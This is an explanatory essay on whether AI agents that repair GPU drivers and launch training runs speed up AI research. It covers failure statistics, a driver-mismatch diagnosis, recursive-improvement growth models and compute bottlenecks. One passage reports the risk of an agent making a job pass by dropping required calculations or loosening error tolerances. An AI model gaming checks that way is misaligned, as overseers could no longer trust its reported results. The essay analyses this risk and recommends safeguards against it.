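# AI Agents That Repair Their Own Computing Environments and Launch Training Runs: Do They Speed Up AI Research?

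## What running an AI experiment involves and where it fails

Most AI research consists of experiments on computers. Researchers change something about how a model learns, train the model, measure the result and choose what to try next. Part of this work is now done by AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents can find out why a program has lost access to the graphics processor (GPU) it needs, repair the software that connects them, such as a broken GPU driver, and start training another model. These abilities bear on an old argument that AI able to improve AI would progress ever faster, but how much of AI research do they automate?

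In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI staff reported that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as anecdotal evidence, and attendance does not directly measure research speed. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Agents can therefore take over a chore without changing who chooses what to study. How much of a researcher's work that chore makes up depends on what an experiment involves.

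### Models, training and agents

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers. A training run is one execution of the process that adjusts them, and it may last minutes on one GPU or months on thousands. Pretraining is the first, general stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training covers the later stages, which shape particular skills and behaviour. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts at a task are scored and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reads OpenAI's data as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining has been improving again since.

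A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test in which agents train small models, describes the model as the reasoning engine and the scaffold as the layer that gives it tools and manages the loop. In that loop, the scaffold passes the model a task, the model proposes a command, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output so the model can propose the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers as common tools. What an agent can repair therefore depends partly on the model's knowledge, but also on which commands the scaffold will run and which user account it runs them under.

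### The layers under a training run

GPUs do the arithmetic, and large clusters group them into servers, or nodes, often with eight GPUs each. Memory faults are common. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a pretraining run on 32,000 GPUs in which faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 155 interruptions, or 22.9% of the total.

The driver is the software layer above the hardware, through which the operating system and programs control the GPU. *Why CUDA Compatibility*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, divides the driver into components inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a library that ordinary programs call. A typical driver fault is a version mismatch between the two. The driver also reports hardware faults as numbers called XID codes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a record of pretraining on a 504-GPU cluster, gives a different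 repair for each code. Code 79 means the GPU has dropped off the server's internal connection, and the node needs a reboot. Code 119, a timeout in the GPU's control firmware, requires resetting that GPU. After code 31, a memory page fault, restarting the program is enough.

CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for writing programs that run on its GPUs, includes a compiler, a runtime and libraries. Problems often arise when new hardware needs a newer version of CUDA than some other tool supports. When the cluster that Lablup studied was new, Triton, a compiler for GPU code, did not yet support CUDA 13.0, and part of the model's code failed to compile.

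When many GPUs train one model, they must combine their results at every step, using a communication library such as NCCL on NVIDIA hardware or RCCL on AMD hardware. If one network card fails, all the other GPUs wait until a time limit expires. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that the resulting timeout gives little information about its cause. In one case, engineers traced a stalled job to a faulty network card and moved the job to healthy nodes. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes running small communication tests to find bad cards, which is tedious on a large cluster. The team also set long time limits so that hangs of one to three minutes would not crash the run, although this meant some hangs might go unnoticed.

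A container packages a program with its libraries and settings so that it behaves the same on any machine. But it shares the host's kernel, so it still depends on the kernel part of the host's GPU driver. *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Roy Belio, Red Hat, 2026) describes a typical failure. The container included compatibility libraries for CUDA 12.8. On nodes with a newer driver, programs loaded those libraries instead of the host's and stopped with a driver-mismatch error. A one-line change to the library search path fixed the problem.

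On a shared cluster, a job scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns GPUs to job requests. Failures at this stage are often clerical errors. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026), which describes an agent system for running scientific jobs on university clusters, reports a job that failed because its submission script used an unset variable.

The training code loads the data, computes the model's error and updates the parameters. A classic bug leaves some of the numbers in the main processor's memory while the rest are on the GPU. Liu and colleagues planted this bug in a two-GPU test program, which ran correctly for 150 seconds before it stopped.

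Checkpoints are copies of the model's state that the code saves to storage at intervals so that a run can resume after a crash. They fail when storage cannot keep up. Lablup and its partners found a storage bottleneck at around 60 nodes that had never appeared in tests on two to four nodes, so a full run can stall even after a small test passes.

Because the GPUs work in lockstep, one bad component can stop the whole job. Failures are common on big clusters, and Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Finding the layer at fault takes skill. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the message identifying the root cause may be buried among thousands of secondary errors. Whoever reads the log must also tell an infrastructure failure from a framework error or a bug in the user's script, because retrying on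 other hardware may get around a broken GPU but won't fix a bug.

Some faults produce no error message. On Lablup's cluster, a few nodes kept running but slowed down, and operators noticed only when they compared speeds across sessions. Corrupted or invalid numbers can be worse. They caused 37 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

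### A driver failure, step by step

Suppose a server installs a software update overnight and nobody reboots it. In the morning, a training job fails within seconds with an error that no GPU is available.

Diagnosis starts with the job's own log, which any user may read. It also requires knowing the possible causes: the job may not have requested a GPU, the container may not expose it, or there may be a problem with the driver. On a Kubernetes cluster, the container may never start, leaving no training log. *How to resolve "Failed to initialize NVML"*, from the software vendor D2iQ, shows the error in the cluster's list of events instead, so the user needs permission to view that list.

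The next step is to run `nvidia-smi`, which reports the state of the GPUs and requires a login or a job on the affected node. In this case it returns "Failed to initialize NVML: Driver/library version mismatch" (NVML is the library the command relies on). The exact wording matters because different messages can require different repairs. According to Ubuntu's *Troubleshoot your NVIDIA GPU and drivers*, "No devices were found" can appear because an open-source driver has loaded in place of NVIDIA's, which needs a different repair from a version mismatch.

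The kernel log confirms the diagnosis. Ubuntu's instructions show how to read it with administrator rights, and in their example the library is at version 570.172.08 and the kernel module is at 570.158.01. The driver includes both parts. The update replaced the library files on disk, but the old module, loaded at the last boot, stayed in memory. Someone who doesn't know this might reinstall CUDA or the training framework, which would not fix the mismatch. Some version differences are harmless. NVIDIA guarantees that a newer driver works with an older CUDA toolkit and, within limits, that an older driver works with a newer toolkit.

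Fixing the mismatch means changing either the loaded kernel module or the libraries. Ubuntu's remedy is to reboot, which loads the updated module. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, under *Failed to initialize NVML*, suggests bringing the libraries to the module's version, or removing and reinstalling the driver. All of these fixes require administrator rights, and a reboot also ends every other job on the node, so somebody has to know who else is using it. Data centres plan driver changes in advance for reasons like these. If a program instead needs a newer CUDA version than the driver supports, administrators can install the compatibility package described in NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* without changing the kernel driver. Belio's container problem looked much like the server's, but anyone who could edit the container could fix it.

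The engineer then runs a small test. NVIDIA's sample program `deviceQuery` lists the GPU, prints the driver and runtime versions, and reports a pass or a failure. It runs from an ordinary user account. It doesn't check the network or storage, so a careful engineer also runs the real job for a few steps.

The last step is to resubmit the job, from its latest checkpoint if there is one. This requires an account with GPU hours left and the authority to use them. It also requires checking the first results to confirm that training continues from where it stopped.

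An agent can diagnose a version mismatch and still lack the permissions to fix it. In the ASCEND system, the agent uses the researcher's account and has the same access as the researcher. Requests for resources beyond the original authorisation go back to a person. Such an account normally cannot reboot a node on a shared cluster, but the agent could alert an administrator or resubmit the job with that node excluded. A version mismatch is also among the easier failures to repair, because the problem is stated in the error message and public guides explain the fix. Repairing one is therefore better evidence of access and competent reading than of research ability.

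Running an AI experiment is also a different job from writing a driver. *An AI agent now checks its own driver code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on an agent that rewrote and debugged the AMD display driver of an old MacBook, using the laptop's webcam and a mirror to check the picture. That is harder programming, but the agent was working on a laptop's display and didn't have to deal with a training cluster.

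### Where repair and launching belong in AI research

The research group Epoch AI has proposed a way to place such tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its model from the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks, and it divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six phases. OpenAI, which has adopted the scheme for its own records, summarises the phases roughly as follows:

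- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyse: experiments, models, models in use, and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

The Run phase has three parts: watching runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping clusters working and quick to recover, and keeping models available to users. The driver repair is part of the cluster work. Starting a job is also part of Run, but writing its code is part of Build and choosing its purpose is part of Decide. Both abilities in the opening question therefore fall mainly within one of the six phases. The phases differ in how many hours they take and how much depends on them, so the two abilities are not necessarily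 a sixth of AI research.

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. A 3 means the AI does large chunks under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Because each task is rated separately, an agent could score 5 at restarting failed jobs and 1 at deciding which jobs should get GPUs. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It adds that future systems might make progress in ways unlike today's human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

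### Three meanings of "launching a run"

Reports that an agent "trained a model" can describe very different amounts of initiative.

In the simplest case, the agent starts a job that a person has specified. The ASCEND paper describes its system's scope as the reliable operation of an already specified computation. In its test, a planted bug stopped the program, and a version with one changed line was running 29 seconds after the scheduler logged the failure. No transcript of the agent's session was kept, so it is unclear how much of the repair was the agent's own.

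An agent can also choose which experiments to run towards a goal set by a person. Belio's trial used autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a small model's training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and otherwise reverts it. Over more than 20 hours, the agent ran 198 experiments without human help and kept 29 of the changes. The model's prediction error on held-out text fell by 2.3%. The agent found, for example, that smaller batches of data, which allow more updates in five minutes, worked better than a larger model. It made these choices itself, but people had supplied the starting code, the time limit, the measure of success and a research strategy. *PostTrainBench* also sets the goal and leaves the method to the agent, which receives a pretrained model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU,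 and must raise the score by whatever training it thinks best.

Headlines tend to leave out the work people do. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* covers a project in which agents read papers, picked training methods and edited code for eight robot stations. The researchers set the tasks, supplied example videos of success and failure, and gave feedback while the agents prepared the workspace.

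The remaining meaning is that an agent decides, unprompted, to train a model. It concludes that a new model is needed, settles what the model is for, and commits the computing power. ASCEND, autoresearch and the robot project did not do this, and success at starting or choosing experiments is not evidence of it. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol training Luna. The simpler tasks also vary in difficulty. OpenAI counts launching and monitoring training runs as separate tasks, and its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put agents' unaided success at 35% for launching and 79% for monitoring.

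### Verifiable tasks and open-ended research

Autoresearch works as well as it does because its task is verifiable, meaning a program can score the result automatically. The agent discarded 169 of its 198 experiments, some of which failed badly, but it lost little time because each experiment took five minutes and was judged by a single number. Driver repair is similarly easy to check, since the GPU either responds or does not.

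Automatic checks can still mislead. A job that runs to the end may have computed the wrong thing, as happened with the corrupted numbers on the 32,000-GPU cluster. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent must not make a job succeed by dropping required calculations or loosening an error tolerance, and they recommend keeping the success criteria outside the files the agent can edit.

Open-ended research requires judgement about the question, the method and the standard of success. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2, an early language model, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success or failure. Researchers disagreed about the importance of this gap in 2024, when Epoch AI interviewed some of them about tests of automated research for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six predicted that systems able to solve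 the test tasks would automate AI research significantly, and some descriptions of their work suggested that such systems might take over half of their hours. Two were more sceptical, because real research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks. One participant cautioned that the effect on research as a whole could be much greater or much smaller than the share of hours automated.

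## The recursive-improvement argument and what automating one step can add

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

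That conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that better machines keep arriving but at longer intervals. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and add that progress may also stall if something other than intelligence runs short, such as data or computing power.

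Two researchers who co-wrote the paper discuss the several senses of "recursive self-improvement" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities. Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI to its own development, and others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In the loose sense, it is already happening, since agents repair the jobs that train new models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

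### The argument premise by premise

Recent versions of the argument replace Good's single machine with a large workforce of AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed and asks whether better software would be enough. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods, data and scaffolds. The argument has four premises:

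1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to analysing results.
2. A company can run enough of these systems to supply far more research labour than its human staff.
3. The extra labour speeds up progress even though the company has no more GPUs than before.
4. Each improvement in software adds enough research labour to outweigh the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

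Good argued for the first premise and took the rest for granted. The second premise depends on how much computing power a model needs to run. Training a large model takes far more than running one copy of it, and Forethought estimates that the hardware used to train a leading model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first systems able to do the work might be slow. If a system needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

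Troubleshooting and launching runs are only part of the work that the first premise covers, and the rest may be much harder to automate. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Repairs also bear on the third premise, because a GPU that returns to service can run experiments without anyone buying another. Repairs and restarts are not evidence for the fourth premise, because an agent's skill at them does not change how hard the next improvement in training methods is to find.

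### Hours, waiting time and idle GPUs

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 6 of them, or 15%, fixing failed jobs and submitting new ones. If an agent takes over all of this, the researcher has 40 hours for other work instead of 34, or 1.18 times as much. If checking the agent's repairs takes 2 hours a week, the researcher has 38 hours, or 1.12 times as much. The gain also depends on having something useful to do with the extra time. On a team that is waiting for GPUs, extra hours may add very little.

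Waiting time is a separate source of delay. Jobs finish or crash at night and at weekends, and nobody may look at them until the next working day. Suppose an experiment runs for 20 hours, its result determines the next experiment, and 4 hours pass on average before someone acts on it. Each cycle then takes 24 hours on average. An agent that responds at once cuts this to 20 hours, so the team completes 1.2 times as many cycles. The agent can remove the whole delay only if it can choose the next experiment as well as restart a crashed one. The gain is smaller for researchers who run many independent experiments at once, because they can work on the others in the meantime.

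The third benefit is that the hardware spends more of its time on useful work. Suppose a company's GPUs spend 60% of their hours on useful training and the rest on failed jobs or waiting for repairs. If agents raise that share to 75%, the same GPUs can run 75/60 = 1.25 times as many experiments of the same size. Progress may speed up by less than 25%, since researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first.

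A company cannot simply multiply the three gains, which would give 1.76. A single repair may save a researcher's time, shorten the wait and free a GPU. If GPUs sit idle less because repairs are faster, multiplying the gains in waiting time and GPU use counts some of the same improvement twice.

### Amdahl's law

The calculation for researcher hours is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it gets faster. To derive it, let a piece of research take 1 unit of time. Agents make a share s of the work k times as fast, so that share now takes s/k. The rest still takes 1 − s. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

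S = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k becomes very large, s/k shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − s). Full automation of 15% of the work therefore gives at most 1/0.85, or about 1.18. Full automation of 90% gives at most 10. The shares in this table are illustrative and do not come from measurements of AI research:

| Share of work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
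|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.17 | 100 |

When agents handle only 15% of the work, making them faster hardly matters. An agent that repairs drivers instantly would save little more time overall than one that repairs them ten times as fast as a person. The share of the work that agents can do matters more, because the maximum overall speed-up rises steeply as that share approaches 100%. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law to argue that even a hundredfold speed-up of some research tasks would have a small overall effect if many hard bottlenecks remained.

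The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice they might change how they work. If experiments become very easy to run, a team may try twenty ideas instead of thinking for a week about which one to try. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general limit for this situation, assuming an unlimited supply of AI labour:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

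Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. At σ = 0, no substitution is possible and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the limit for a 15% share rises from 1.18 to 1.38, and the limit for a 90% share rises from 10 to 100. Amdahl's law can therefore understate the benefit of automating a chore, particularly when agents already do most of the other work.

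### What happens when AI supplies the research effort

Both formulas describe a single speed-up, while the recursive argument concerns a series of speed-ups, in which each improvement to AI also makes AI better at finding the next one.

Forethought illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same hardware to run two AI researchers. If each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (6, then 18), the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into 8 months, though physical limits would stop the process before then. In both cases AI improves AI and improvements get harder to find, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for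 each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

Economists express the same idea with a growth model. Let A be the level of the software and E the amount of research effort. The model states that

growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because people working in parallel repeat some of each other's work. The exponent β expresses how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time the software doubles in quality, so a company with a fixed human staff would see its progress slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more researchers.

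If AI does all the research, a better A also means more effort. Suppose that E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

The growth rate now rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. If λ is 0.4 instead, then r = 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93.

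These are small changes. After ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, the growth rate has doubled in the first example and halved in the second. A value of r slightly above 1 would therefore accelerate progress gradually, at least at first. A value below 1 could still allow rapid progress for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, even though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

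The argument's assumption that E grows in proportion to A does not hold for agents that only troubleshoot and launch runs. A better model may repair jobs faster, but people still do the other 85% of the work in the earlier example, so effort can rise by a factor of at most 1.18, however good the model becomes. The value of r has its full effect only once AI can do nearly all the research.

### Published estimates of r

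Researchers estimate r from years when people did the research, by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. If software efficiency doubles once each time the total research to date doubles, r is 1. Forethought collects several such estimates by Epoch AI. The central value is 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. None of these estimates measures the whole process of developing a language model.

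Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it in steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
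| No larger machines on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Several steps change the estimate by more than the difference between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without the adjustment for post-training, for instance, the estimate would be about 0.8 and the model would predict a slowdown.

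Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's guess for a world with fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), put r for software at around 1, perhaps slightly higher. They give about even odds that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration if no one chose to slow progress down. They think acceleration is more likely if AI also designs chips and robots build them, since r appears to be higher in those industries. However, those processes involve factories and take longer.

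In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill examined the quality of this evidence. One set of their estimates used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. This misses ideas that come from elsewhere, such as residual connections, a technique used in language models that owes much to research on computer vision. Another estimate used OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year over the same period. With computing power given two-thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

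Both methods also assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but the evidence for this is weak. More fundamentally, economists designed the growth model for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an AI company that automated its research might increase its research labour a thousandfold. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could make almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also treats a more intelligent AI system as equivalent to some number of extra copies, and nobody knows what that number should be. The estimates make it plausible that r is above 1 but are too uncertain to establish it.

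### Whether labour can replace computing power

The simple growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, but experiments need both labour and computing power, and automating research multiplies only the labour. Critics of the argument think a huge AI workforce would soon be waiting for GPUs. Whether they are right depends on how well labour can replace computing power.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, again written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another, here labour and computing power. At σ = 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, just as a second taxi driver is no use without a second taxi. Between 0 and 1, some replacement is possible, but the scarcer input still sets an upper limit on output. Above 1, output can keep growing even if only one of the inputs grows.

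Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), apply this to the recursive argument. If σ is above 1, acceleration requires r to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, because only labour's share of research effort grows. With a share of one third, r would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, additional labour eventually adds almost nothing, so acceleration would require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because progress would then accelerate even without automation.

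They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. The size of this response gives σ = 2.58, which means labour and computing power can easily substitute for each other.

The second calculation counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a nearly full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that they could not do without such experiments. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour cannot replace large experiments at all.

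So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need more computing power in general or more experiments at the largest scale. The data are also poor, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years. They set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this effectively assumes a constant number of large experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong.

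Many models use σ = 1 as a compromise, but those that do still differ in how much they reduce r. Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour, but in their model software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast. They then reduce r from 4 to 3 to account for computing power that has stopped growing. Ho and Whitfill also consider σ = 1, but they give computing power two-thirds of the weight and so divide r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden justify their smaller correction by arguing that companies have not been running more full-size experiments even as computing power has grown, because the models have grown with it.

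Forethought offers other reasons to think that the bottleneck might not hold:

- More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the same hardware can run more of them.
- Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.
- Research could shift towards scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning, which need less computing.
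- Abundant labour could make each experiment more useful, by removing bugs before it starts, watching it constantly and stopping it once the result is clear.

Agents that troubleshoot and monitor training runs already do some of the work in the last item. The first item is less convincing if useful experiments must be close in scale to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms raise the effective size of both the experiments and the final training run, so the number of near-full-size experiments stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues add that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, a company with fixed hardware may discover methods it lacks the computing power to exploit.

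Training time could also be a bottleneck, since a leading model may take months to train and cannot help research until it is ready. Forethought replies that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, in which case training time would delay acceleration but not prevent it. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make a run three times shorter and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model more capable.

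The debate also affects how much the three benefits of troubleshooting are worth. If σ = 1 and computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the 1.18-fold gain in researcher hours raises research effort by only 6%, while the 1.25-fold gain in GPU use raises it by 16%. Together they raise it by about 22%. If σ is close to zero and GPUs are scarce, the saved hours add almost nothing, while the recovered GPUs raise research effort proportionally. The compute objection therefore weakens the benefit of returning GPUs to use the least. But use cannot exceed 100%, so a company that starts at 60% can gain a factor of 1.67 at most.

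### Telling a one-off gain from a feedback loop

Suppose that agents take over the illustrative 15% of research work at a company whose research effort is otherwise growing steadily. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, software progress becomes about 10% faster at first. But the company uses up the easier improvements sooner, so progress gradually slows to its earlier rate. In the long run, the company's software is about 1.2 times as good as it would have been without the agents. If software efficiency triples every year, this is a constant lead of about two months.

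In a feedback loop, each new model would add a further gain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how large that gain must be for acceleration to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Under their assumptions, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold.

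The survey figure probably overstates the gain, and labour is only one part of research effort, so the true average may be lower than 9%. But the effect of each point appears to be increasing, and an average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the latest models. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A feedback loop can also start and then run out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training depends on two processes and AI can improve only one. As that process becomes cheaper, the other makes up more of the total cost, so further improvements to the first matter less. Some processes are also close to their limits. If the code that runs on a GPU already reaches half the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double the code's speed. The loop may also be confined to verifiable tasks, in which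 case AI could get steadily better at making training efficient without improving as quickly at work that is harder to score.

Researchers could test for a feedback loop by giving similar research teams successive generations of AI models while keeping their staff and computing power the same. Faster progress in AI as a whole would not be enough evidence, because companies are also adding staff and GPUs. If agents mainly remove a chore, the first capable model should help a great deal and later ones should add little. In a self-sustaining loop, each new generation would raise research output enough to meet the threshold. The test would need to measure useful discoveries, because agents could increase the number of completed runs just by repeating easy experiments.

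Experiments could also help settle the compute debate. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for additional people. A simpler option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would change little, agents that save researchers' time will not start a feedback loop, however reliably they repair computing environments.

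## What computing failures cost and how well agents repair them

Repairs can recover only the time lost to failures. Better repairs could add a great deal of useful training at a company whose GPUs spend 60% of their hours on it, as in the earlier example, but even perfect repairs would add only about 3% at a company already at 97%. Published records of large training runs include figures near both, and the company that reached 97% used conventional software.

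### How often training jobs fail

When Meta trained OPT-175B, an early large language model, dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time, according to a survey cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). Meta later trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Because one failed part can stop a whole training job, the average time between failures shrinks as the number of parts grows. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with 100,000 network links. If each link lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours, the first failure should come after about 26 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a similar estimate of one GPU failure about every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Other faults slow a job without stopping it. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72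 minutes on average.

Most research jobs are much smaller. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 GPUs. Of about 4 million jobs, fewer than 1% ran at the 4,000-GPU scale, and those used 12% of the computing power. An experiment on one GPU rarely has a hardware fault, but it can still crash from a bug or a full disk.

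*GPUAlert* (2026) draws on several earlier studies to estimate that large production clusters lose roughly 40% of their jobs before completion. The share of computing power lost may be different, because the estimate counts a job that crashes in its first minute the same as one that crashes after a week. Infrastructure faults account for most of the GPU-hours that failed jobs waste.

### What goes wrong

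A more detailed breakdown comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, recorded 55,365 incidents in three months, across 778,135 training jobs. Grouped by symptom, they were:

| Symptom | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA error | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Main processor overloaded or out of memory | 11,662 | 21.1% |
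| Staff restarted the job to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |
| Job hung without an error | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Disk or file system problem | 5,082 | 9.2% |
| Network error | 1,599 | 2.9% |
| Container, operating system or outside service | 1,112 | 2.0% |
| Training slowed down | 442 | 0.8% |
| GPU memory error | 188 | 0.3% |
| Invalid numbers in the results | 148 | 0.3% |
| GPU unavailable | 76 | 0.1% |

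A broken GPU driver would often be counted in the last row. Kokolis and colleagues list driver faults among the likely causes of an unavailable GPU, along with overheating and a bad connection to the server. The last row made up about one in 700 incidents at ByteDance. Some driver faults probably show up as CUDA errors instead, so their true share may be higher. Even so, an agent that could repair only drivers would prevent few of these interruptions.

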